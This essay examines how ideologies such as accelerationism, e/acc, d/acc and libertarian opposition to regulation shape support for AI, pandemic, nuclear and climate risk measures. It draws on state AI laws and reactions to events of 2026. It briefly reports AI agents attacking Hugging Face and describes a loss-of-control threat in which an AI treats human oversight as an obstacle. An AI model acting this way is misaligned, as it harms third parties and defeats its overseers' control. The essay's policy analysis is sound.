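# How Ideological Commitments Shape Attitudes to Catastrophic and Existential Risk Mitigation

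## The risks, the measures and the meaning of ideology

Ideological commitments are settled general views about progress, markets, government or nation that people bring to a new question. They affect how people respond to proposals for lowering the risk of a very large disaster, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war, extreme climate change or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Two people may read the same evidence and still disagree about what to do. One may regard slower technological progress as a serious harm in itself, distrust regulators, or put the strength of their own country first. The other may believe that the possible harm is large enough to justify precautions before the danger is proven. Most research on this pattern concerns climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. AI is the newer case, and several American states have now passed AI laws that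 researchers can use to compare these positions.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a large share of humanity or of the world economy. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Most catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual meaning. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to explain what sets existential risks apart. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could have descendants for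 as long as the Earth stays habitable, which may be another billion years. A person who rejects this reasoning can still want to prevent both wars for the sake of the people they would kill, but will not rank extinction so far above every other disaster.

The amount of harm that counts as catastrophic is partly a matter of choice. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 25% of the world's population together with severe disruption of food supply or other critical systems, and the threshold for "global decimation" at 10%, but described both figures as partly arbitrary. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives no numerical threshold. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale, and limits existential risk to extinction.

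State laws on AI use the term "catastrophic risk" for much smaller harms. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 (AGORA policy archive, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines it as a risk that an AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the California figure. A legislator can therefore vote for such a law without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

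The four dangers differ in how well history and science document them.

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025). That is a global catastrophe in the broad sense of the U.S. Code, but it falls below both thresholds in *Climate Endgame*. "Mirror bacteria" are a possible existential risk. They are synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, and they might escape the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Experts disagree widely about the chance that engineered organisms will cause human extinction. Two researchers cited in the review called it extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century.

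Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global food insecurity and famine* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, as soot in the atmosphere disrupted the climate and harvests failed. Another modelling team expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider direct extinction unlikely. The existential danger is that the survivors might not withstand a further shock, or might never recover.

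*Climate change.* In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, Kemp and colleagues expect about 2 billion people to live by 2070 in places with a mean annual temperature above 29 °C, compared with 30 million today. Crop failures and collapsing states across these places would be a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe would need something more extreme, such as the sudden loss of cloud cover that occurs in some simulations and adds about 8 °C of warming. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study such cases but replied that research and public debate already give them great weight.

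*AI.* A model that helped a small group make and release a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe. The existential risk is that people lose control of a system that plans better than they do and treats human oversight as an obstacle. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome. Many leading researchers think such an outcome is highly unlikely, and there is no past case to check either view against.

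The definition of existential risk itself contains a view about technology. Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe a future in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, objected that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would then rank among the worst outcomes, which few people would accept. They added that transhumanists, who hope to overcome the biological limits of human beings, see a risk in slower progress, while others see it in faster progress. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also found the notion not completely clear. The definition is firmer about extinction than about lost potential. People who disagree about whether a halt to AI development would be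 an existential risk may agree on every fact and differ over what potential is worth keeping.

### Seven kinds of measure

A mitigation measure is any rule, agreement or practice meant to lower a catastrophic or existential risk. The main proposals are of seven kinds.

| Measure | Of whom | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers | Publish how they assess and manage the danger, and report accidents |
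| Independent audit | Developers | Let an outside examiner check whether they keep to the rules |
| Approval before release | Developers | Wait for a regulator's permission before putting a product into use |
| Liability | Whoever causes harm | Compensate the victims afterwards, usually through the courts |
| Export and security controls | Sellers and holders of sensitive technology | Withhold it from certain foreign buyers and guard it against theft |
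| A pause | Developers and researchers | Stop a line of work for a set time or until it meets stated conditions |
| International agreement | Governments | Accept common limits on what they and their companies may do |

One law may combine several of these. California's law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

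State fines are easy to confuse with liability, under which courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but victims receive none of the money. According to the legal publication WSGR Data Advisor, the Illinois and New York laws both expressly rule out private lawsuits under them. Someone who wants liability therefore does not get it from these laws.

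Biology and nuclear arms provide examples of the last two measures in the table. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the development and use of biological weapons, though ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think states could conceivably be pursuing them in secret. They also list the non-renewal of the New START nuclear treaty among the reasons for concern about nuclear war.

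### What an ideological commitment is

An ideological commitment is general, and people hold it before they consider a particular case. Someone who thinks that governments usually make markets work worse leans against a bill requiring AI audits before reading it. Three other things can produce the same leaning, and observers often mistake them for ideology.

The first is party membership. A party's line can change within weeks while its members' general views stay the same, and members may follow the new line because of an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure that followers use to form an opinion. Surveys can measure party membership and general views separately. *Which political ideologies make people more likely to dismiss the risk* (2022), from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports on work by Yilang Peng of the University of Georgia, who asked about 500 Americans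 for their party, their place on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and their agreement with statements that measure particular ideologies. Respondents who endorsed libertarianism, which puts individual liberty first and opposes most government involvement in private and economic life, were less concerned about COVID-19 and more opposed to government action such as mask mandates. So were respondents who rejected social equality as a goal. Peng then analysed a national election survey of 7,449 adults and found the same two ideologies linked to opposition to the government's response. Party and the liberal–conservative scale still helped shape attitudes, so neither kind of explanation replaces the other.

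Financial interest is the expectation of gaining or losing money from a measure. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement like that of Illinois, but according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped from the law after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Technology lobbyists also fought the Illinois bill fiercely, but Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies it binds, did not join them. Companies facing the same duty do not always act alike. The two companies' abstention is poor evidence of ideology, however, because a company may also expect an audit to reassure its customers.

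A factual belief about the risk is an estimate, such as a 10% chance that AI causes extinction. Two people who share that estimate may disagree about pausing AI development because they have different views on what society would lose from a pause or who would obey it.

A rough way to tell ideological commitment apart from party loyalty, self-interest and factual belief is to imagine changing one thing at a time. If a man's party reversed its position and he followed, his opinion rested on party loyalty. If he stopped opposing an audit after selling his shares in an AI company, his opinion rested on self-interest. If he stopped supporting an audit after lowering his estimate of the danger, it rested on a factual belief. An opinion that survives all three changes may well reflect an ideological commitment. In practice the causes overlap, since people choose their parties and employers partly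 for ideological reasons, and a survey can only separate them statistically.

### Three routes from commitment to attitude

A commitment can act on belief in the danger, on the valuation of the remedy, or on trust in whoever would carry the remedy out. A simple formula keeps the routes apart. A person who weighed a measure strictly by its expected results would support it when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

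where *p* is the probability of the disaster as that person sees it, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the measure would remove, and *C* everything the person counts as a cost of the measure, including delay and lost liberty. Few people calculate in this way, but each route has its place in the formula. Belief in the danger is *p*. A commitment may lower it directly, or through solution aversion, which is doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy proposed for it. The valuation of the remedy is *C*: a libertarian counts a government order as a cost even when obeying it is cheap. Trust mostly affects *r*, because a measure in the hands of an incompetent or captured body removes little risk, though fear of abuse also raises *C*.

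Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer sees a 2% chance that a large developer's model will contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion. She thinks an audit by a private firm with good technical staff would remove a quarter of the risk, a benefit of $500 million. She estimates that the audit would cost $100 million in fees and delay, so she accepts it.

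Now a government agency is to carry out the same audit, with the same access and checklist. The engineer expects its inspectors to lack expertise and yield to political pressure, so that they would remove only a twentieth of the risk, a benefit of $100 million. She adds $150 million to the $100 million cost for the chance that the agency leaks trade secrets or uses its findings to favour one company over another. The cost now exceeds the benefit, so she rejects the audit, although her estimate of the danger is still 2%. A pollster who asked her only about the agency would record her as an opponent of audits and might wrongly conclude that she thinks AI is harmless.

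The Illinois law falls between her two cases. The developer hires the auditor, who must have demonstrated technical expertise, but the state requires the audit and receives the report. The engineer might accept the auditor and still object to the state's requirement. If a long record of competent and impartial work by the state would change her mind, she objected because she distrusted the state. If no such record would change her mind, she objects to state power itself, and her commitment affects how she values the remedy. A person with the opposite commitment, who distrusts any auditor chosen by the company being audited, could share her 2% estimate and give the reverse answers.

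Peng's surveys bear on more than one of these routes because they cover concern about the virus, opposition to the measures, and trust in science, which also shaped attitudes. They cannot show whether low concern or opposition came first. Dislike of mandates may have lowered people's concern, or low concern may have made mandates seem pointless.

### Why left and right are too coarse

Views on markets, authority, nation and technology vary separately. Even with only two positions on each, there would be sixteen combinations, all of which a left-right scale has to place on one line. Peng similarly points out that a citizen may be liberal on social welfare and conservative on abortion.

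The loss of detail matters because the seven measures divide people along different lines. A libertarian and a nationalist may both vote for the right, but the libertarian has reason to oppose a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival country as interference with trade, while the nationalist has reason to welcome the ban and distrust a treaty. Two voters on the left may both want a strong state but disagree about a pause in AI development, if one expects publicly funded technology to end poverty and the other expects it to concentrate power. The Illinois audit law does not fit the scale well either. A Democratic governor signed it, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes it as bipartisan, and the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of its kind.

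### What causes a view, and whether it is correct

Surveys, experiments and voting records can show what causes a person's view, but not whether it is correct. An engineer's low opinion of government inspectors, for example, may come from a libertarian upbringing. Somebody would still have to compare audits by government and private inspectors to learn whether the government ones find fewer faults.

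The same holds for those who favour restraint. Cremer and Kemp argue that much of the research on existential risk rests on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations today, combined with other moral views that few people share. They add that how representative a view is does not show whether it is right, but they think it dangerous to rely on one unusual outlook alone while moral questions remain so uncertain. Knowing the cause of a view can still be useful. If someone would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence, their belief gives others no reason to share it, though their arguments for it may be sound.

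## The accelerationist case for moving faster

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological progress, especially in AI, and that slowing it is the greater danger. An accelerationist could accept the engineer's 2% estimate and still refuse the private audit, because he considers delay much more harmful than the engineer does. Many accelerationists also think the risk is close to zero. The idea goes back to the 1990s, and its main proponents disagree about whether humans have a place in the future they want to reach sooner.

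### From Nick Land to the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The English philosopher Nick Land belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick University, which wrote about AI when the World Wide Web was still new. His essay *Meltdown* described a "technocapital singularity" in which trade and computing accelerate each other and break up the social order. In his account, markets come to manufacture intelligence, and governments try and fail to regain control. Capital keeps its human features only while it is underdeveloped, and people are a "drag" on it. His best-known line, which The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates to 1994, is that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". *Meltdown* reads more like cyberpunk fiction than argument. It dates a series of thresholds that come closer and closer together until they cluster in 2010 and 2011, but nothing in those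 years fits the description. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) added that the process moves too fast for people to think it through coherently. If he is right, deliberation about mitigation measures will always come too late.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, when an anonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Jezos and another anonymous user, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the nearest thing e/acc has to a founding document. Forbes later revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, according to Studio Dirt. Adams and Hoffman (2024) introduced him in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* as a physicist and the founder of the AI start-up Extropic.

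The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the idea its most widely discussed statement in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. Andreessen (2023) listed Land, Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints" and borrowed Land's notion of a techno-capital machine. Land expected capital to discard people, but Andreessen believes the machine works for people, who will always be its masters. He calls his outlook material rather than political and denies being a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

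### Five premises

Much of the case rests on five premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

The best-supported accelerationist argument is that technological progress has been the main source of human welfare. Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a similar case from life expectancy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that the world wars and the Great Leap Forward appear as dips in the overall rise. But this record covers past technologies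 as a whole, and a new one may not resemble them. Buterin thinks AI is different because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake our own, and he finds few precedents apart from events such as humans surpassing monkeys.

If progress saves lives, more people die when it is delayed. Andreessen calls blocking an AI that would have prevented deaths "a form of murder." Buterin gives more specific examples, including the slow approval of COVID-19 tests and vaccines and of malaria vaccines. He complains that bioethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a late treatment as a statistic. These examples show that delay does harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose earlier AI would save a million lives a year (an invented figure). About 8 billion people are alive today, so a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in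 8,000 would be expected to save as many of them as would die because of it.

Accelerationists also hold that markets correct errors better than planners do. Jezos and bayeslord appeal to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which links improvement to variety. In its simplest form, suppose that each type *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of a population and grows at a fixed rate *w*ᵢ, and that the average rate is *w̄*. Then

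d*w̄*/d*t* = Σ *x*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)²

The right-hand side is the variance in growth rates. If half the firms in an industry grow at 2% a year and half at 6%, the average growth rate starts at 4% and at first rises by 0.04 percentage points a year, as the faster firms become a larger share of the industry. If a regulator made all the firms alike, the average would stop rising. Jezos and bayeslord add that planners use crude models and poor information, an argument close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem. They also argue that corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it.

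The theorem gives less support than they suggest. In the theorem, fitness means growth, and a firm that skips safety tests may grow faster than one that runs them. Selection also works by eliminating failures. An industry can improve this way because other firms survive, but if humanity died out, there would be no others left to select from.

Accelerationists also argue that growth pays for safety. Andreessen credits technology with ending past problems, from hunger to pandemics, and contrasts the environmental ruin of the Soviet Union with the United States, where carbon emissions per person are lower than a century ago. Buterin agrees that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but argues that this doesn't happen automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because worry about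 the climate led companies and governments to pay for research. Ozone loss and air pollution were also slow enough that people could act after noticing the damage, which might not be possible in a sudden catastrophe.

The last premise is that a widely spread technology is safer than a concentrated one. Andreessen trusts markets to prevent monopolies and praises technology as open to anyone with a cheap laptop. Buterin also fears concentration, since AI surveillance could let a very small elite control a whole country. But people can fear concentration without wanting to move faster. In nine small polls Buterin ran on social media, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay of advanced AI for everyone to a monopoly for any single company, government or international body.

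He also doubts that power would stay spread out. It took deliberate effort to reduce the share of Ethereum's network running on its leading software from over 70% to under 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead of its rivals very quickly. Another difficulty is that spreading a technology also spreads the ability to attack with it.

### The thermodynamic argument

E/acc also has an argument that does not depend on human welfare. Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. They conclude that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In their view, life spreads because it does this well, intelligence helps life find resources, and capitalism is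 a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. E/acc therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process.

The physics does not go that far. They trace dissipative adaptation to a family of results that includes the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which relates the probability of a process to that of its exact reversal:

*P*(forward) / *P*(reverse) = *e*^(Δ*S*/*k*)

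Here Δ*S* is the entropy produced and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The formula explains why eggs break and do not reassemble themselves, but it gives no basis for judging one future better than another. A flourishing city and a burning one, for example, both produce entropy.

Jezos and bayeslord also change terms partway through their argument. They first describe a universe that favours turning free energy into entropy, then describe civilisations that turn it into "utility". Unlike entropy, which is a physical quantity, utility depends on a judgement about what is worth having.

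Even if nature does have such a tendency, it doesn't follow that anyone should help it along. A reader commenting on the post gave the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. An accelerationist might answer that resistance is futile, but then help is unnecessary too. If people can slow the process, they still need a reason not to. That reason would have to be moral, so it can't come from thermodynamics. Some people believe, for example, that more intelligence is good whoever or whatever has it.

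### Three attitudes to extinction

Some accelerationists welcome succession by machines. Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos counts himself among the "post-humanists", who think that consciousness must move to other materials to spread to the stars. They could therefore regard the replacement of humans by machines as a success, without necessarily wishing anyone dead, although it would be an existential catastrophe under the U.S. Code's definition. If the machines were not conscious, the outcome would be a failure even by Jezos's own standard. He and bayeslord reply that unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but they merely assume that enough scale produces consciousness.

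Andreessen wants humans to flourish and thinks the danger is negligible. He lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a six-decade campaign of demoralisation and calls his opponents' fears unwarranted. If the danger were tiny, the case for speed would be very strong. But he supports his confidence mainly by asserting that humans will always master their technology, which is what his opponents doubt.

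Others accept that the risk is real but expect faster progress to reduce it. The broad version of this argument is that faster growth gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner, a claim that depends on formal models of growth and risk. Buterin defends a narrower version in which only some technologies should go faster. He takes extinction seriously, citing a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average. He argues that a hostile superintelligence, unlike a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic, might leave no survivors.

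### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He ranks technologies by whether they favour defence or attack, and would speed up the defensive ones. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, had already proposed something similar as "differential technology development". Buterin adds the political argument that a country that is easy to defend has less need of a powerful protector. He argues that Switzerland's mountains helped it to keep a very decentralised government for this reason, and that better defensive technology could do the same for places without mountains.

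He divides defence into four fields, two physical and two informational. The physical fields are large-scale defence, which includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, and biological defence, which includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local laboratories can make. The informational fields are cyber defence, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, as when someone breaks into a digital wallet, and "info-defence", where they often cannot, as with disputed news. For info-defence, he favours tools such as Community Notes, which shows corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve.

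*d/acc* (2025) describes a scenario in which defensive technology might replace government mandates. In 2042 a virus appears that would once have been five times worse than COVID-19. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the virus within a day of its sequencing. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when infected. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak ends without mandates. The numbers are invented, but a libertarian who rejected mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic could accept all of these measures.

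Buterin's plan depends on correctly sorting technologies by whether they favour attack or defence. He admits that a single field can produce both offensive and neutral technologies, as with nuclear weapons and nuclear power. AI is harder to sort, since a model that finds security flaws for the owner of a system can also find them for an intruder. Developers also have to choose defensive technologies when offensive ones, or ones that simply promote growth, pay better, and he agrees that the pursuit of profit will not lead them to do so.

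The objection Vitalik Buterin found most compelling was about time. AI safety researchers told him that artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a person across most tasks, might be three years away, and superintelligence another three. Better vaccines and safer software might not arrive before then. He replied in *d/acc* by saying which restraints he would support.

### Which measures accelerationists accept

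Jezos, bayeslord and Andreessen argue from general principles and do not address each of the seven measures, so some positions in the table are inferences, marked with an asterisk.

| Measure | Welcomes machine successors | Thinks the risk negligible | d/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Refuses if compulsory* | Refuses if compulsory* | Accepts* |
| Independent audit | Refuses if compulsory* | Refuses if compulsory* | No firm position |
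| Approval before release | Refuses* | Refuses* | Wary, since licences can concentrate power |
| Liability | No stated position | No stated position | Accepts as the first choice |
| Export and security controls | No stated position | Unclear | Accepts registration of AI hardware if a pause requires it |
| A pause | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts as a fallback |
| International agreement | Refuses central control* | Refuses central control* | Accepts for a pause, but distrusts a single global AI developer |

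Andreessen's position on export controls is hard to infer because he calls technology universal but also wants the United States and its allies to be stronger than their autocratic rivals.

Buterin prefers liability because it does not tie the law to current technology. California's Senate Bill 1047, the leading AI bill of 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but he notes that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model near the state of the art, cost only $6 million. He would hold users liable, along with the companies that build AI or offer it as a service, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks in the course of a catastrophe. Making owners liable would give them a reason to secure their machines. He concedes that liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

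If liability proved too weak, he would build the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three weekly signatures from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so the signatories could not favour one country or company. This is a strong restraint for an accelerationist to endorse, and it places great trust in the kind of central institution that d/acc is supposed to make less necessary.

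### The response to the incidents of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for leading companies to slow AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he pointed to early signs of self-improving AI and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Responses from Andreessen and Verdon are hard to find. Other investors and executives made arguments like theirs, but few used the e/acc label.

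David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March 2026, conceded the most. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he argued that companies whose unreleased models are truly dangerous should slow themselves down but should not seek special regulatory treatment. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Both men argue more from fear of concentrated power than from the benefits of speed, and both positions allow measures that the manifesto's principles count against.

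Jensen Huang of Nvidia made no such concession. When Donald Trump told him by telephone that a slowdown would help China, Huang promised not to let it happen. George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike argued that slower development would not remove the threat, because existing models can already behave dangerously. This argument fits d/acc's emphasis on defence. Both men also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, and CrowdStrike's shares rose nearly 14% that Monday.

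### Is e/acc a movement?

People have doubted from the beginning that e/acc is a coherent movement. The New Atlantis reports that several users answered Jezos's first announcement by asking what e/acc was, and that the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword". E/acc has no membership, and its followers call it leaderless. Its texts share an enthusiasm for growth and markets and a hostility to central control, but they differ in their aims. Jezos wants intelligence to spread in whatever form, while Andreessen wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more. Buterin describes e/acc more mildly, as appreciating technology's benefits and wanting them sooner, and on that basis calls d/acc a subspecies of it. A person who puts "e/acc" in a profile may therefore look forward to machine successors, think them impossible, or only want medicines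 approved faster.

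## The case against regulation

A person can oppose AI regulation without caring how fast AI develops. Libertarians and other market liberals want the state to interfere as little as possible with private choices and trade. They would object to a licence for AI developers even if it caused no delay, because developers would need official permission to do something that may harm nobody. Adam Thierer, who has argued this case for more than thirty years, says in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that it "is just about freedom". An accelerationist could support a government programme to build data centres, but a consistent libertarian would question why taxpayers should fund it.

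Party loyalty doesn't explain the position either. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked a 291-page Republican draft bill on AI as a "kitchen sink" of regulation.

### What regulators cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked how a society can use its resources well when nobody knows all the relevant facts. Much of what matters is local and temporary, such as which machine stands idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Statistics omit this knowledge because their compilers group together things that differ in location and quality, so a central planner has to decide without it. Prices let people adjust to facts they don't know. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Hayek concluded that people who know the local circumstances should make the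 decisions.

Hayek was writing about the planning of whole economies, so his argument applies to AI rules only by extension. A hospital probably knows better than a regulator whether an imperfect model would still improve on its overworked staff. He also held that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and AI changes quickly. Buterin's example of DeepSeek shows how soon a rule based on training costs can go out of date.

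Hayek's argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. He conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though choosing them remains a problem. Whether a model can help design a pathogen is largely a scientific question, and the people able to answer it work in a few companies, laboratories and government agencies. Prices help little here because the price of a chatbot subscription does not reflect the danger to people who don't subscribe.

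Steven Koonin (2026) of the Hoover Institution nevertheless thinks that governments can regulate the uses of AI more easily than its development at the frontier, because they would struggle to verify what developers around the world were doing. A regulator with all the local knowledge Hayek described about its own country would still face this enforcement problem.

### Whom regulators serve

Public choice theory applies economists' assumption of self-interest to government. Officials want budgets and promotions, and legislators want votes and donations. Suppose a rule costs 30 million customers $2 a year each and earns three established companies $15 million a year each. The customers lose $60 million and the companies gain $45 million, so the rule does more harm than good. But few customers will fight over $2 a year, while each company can afford lobbyists to defend the rule. Theorists call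 the likely result regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* warns that rules based on model size or computing power favour large companies over newcomers. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, adds that established companies exploit fear of new technologies to protect old ones, and quotes Congressman Jim Cooper: "The future has no lobbyists." Legislators can partly meet this objection by exempting small firms, as Illinois did in its audit law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to aim frontier AI rules at large developers instead of at models or uses.

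Small-firm exemptions do not prevent political favouritism. The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a model's release could extract concessions from its developer. Juan Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, sees a similar problem in the events of that summer. The White House had set up supposedly voluntary tests of frontier models. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions, after private negotiations. Londoño complains that nobody knows what made it too dangerous or what later made it safe enough. He considers this worse than a formal licensing agency, which would have to give reasons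 and hear appeals.

Public choice theory is a better argument for rules that officials and lobbyists cannot easily bend than for having no rules, because organised interests also block rules that would benefit the public. Industry pressure, for instance, helped to remove the audit requirement from New York's law. Rules are harder to bend if they have narrow powers, published reasons and an expiry date.

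### Permissionless innovation

Thierer's own argument is about who bears the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, as he describes it, developers must show that a technology will do no harm before using it. Permissionless innovation lets them go ahead unless somebody makes a compelling case that the technology will seriously harm society, and people deal with other problems as they appear.

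He starts from the premise that nobody can foresee everything a technology will do. People learn by using it, and they adapt through better designs, new habits and lawsuits. A rule that prevents trials also prevents this learning, and it may prolong dangers that the technology would have reduced. The public rarely notices these losses, since it never sees the products that developers gave up.

Thierer treats permissionless innovation as a default that allows exceptions. He accepts restrictions on uranium and bazookas, for example. He thinks precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he suggests an "anti-catastrophe principle" for such cases. Even then, he wants a cost-benefit analysis before the state restricts anything.

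### Who has the authority to decide

Some objections concern who makes a rule more than the rule itself. Londoño wants Congress, not the White House, to decide how the government handles dangerous models, by passing a statute that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight.

Other opponents appeal to freedom of speech. If a model's output counts as speech, requiring approval before release may be a "prior restraint", which means making someone get official permission before expressing something. Encode explains that the First Amendment forbids this. The Cato Institute fears that even voluntary standards could narrow lawful speech once courts and government buyers come to expect them. Cato would allow duties that affect content only for a list of catastrophic harms. That might permit a duty to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, but would rule out a duty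 to prevent misinformation.

Constitutional objectors can disagree about preemption, in which a national law bars states from making their own rules. Thierer made the case for it to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025). He argued that the Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and that companies selling one model nationwide must follow the strictest large state's rules. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Defenders of state laws often describe the states as policy laboratories, but Thierer replies that this fails when one or two states effectively set the rule for the rest. An article in Lawfare adds that many state "experiments" lack a testable hypothesis or an expiry date.

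Distrust of central power can also be a reason to let states regulate AI. A single national regulator gives lobbyists one target and leaves no other rules to compare with its own. If Congress bars state AI laws without replacing them, it blocks the legislatures most willing to act. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led the opposition to an early proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), she argued that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens against large technology companies.

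Thierer's case for preemption is in tension with Hayek's argument. Thierer says state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available in Washington. He would leave the states in charge of policing, schools and elections, where local knowledge matters more. Hayek's concession about scientific experts allows for this division. But someone who accepts that Washington has the expertise to oversee frontier models can't easily object that a national safety regulator would know too little.

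### Which measures pass

Market liberals begin with existing laws, under which fraud and discrimination remain illegal when committed with AI. Thierer would supplement these laws with "soft law", meaning informal rules, norms and agreements, and perhaps with tailored liability rules. Insurance could help if insurers charged careless developers more. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, favours clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and suggests checks on who can access the most sensitive capabilities, similar to banks' identity checks. Like Buterin, he also wants defensive AI to spread widely.

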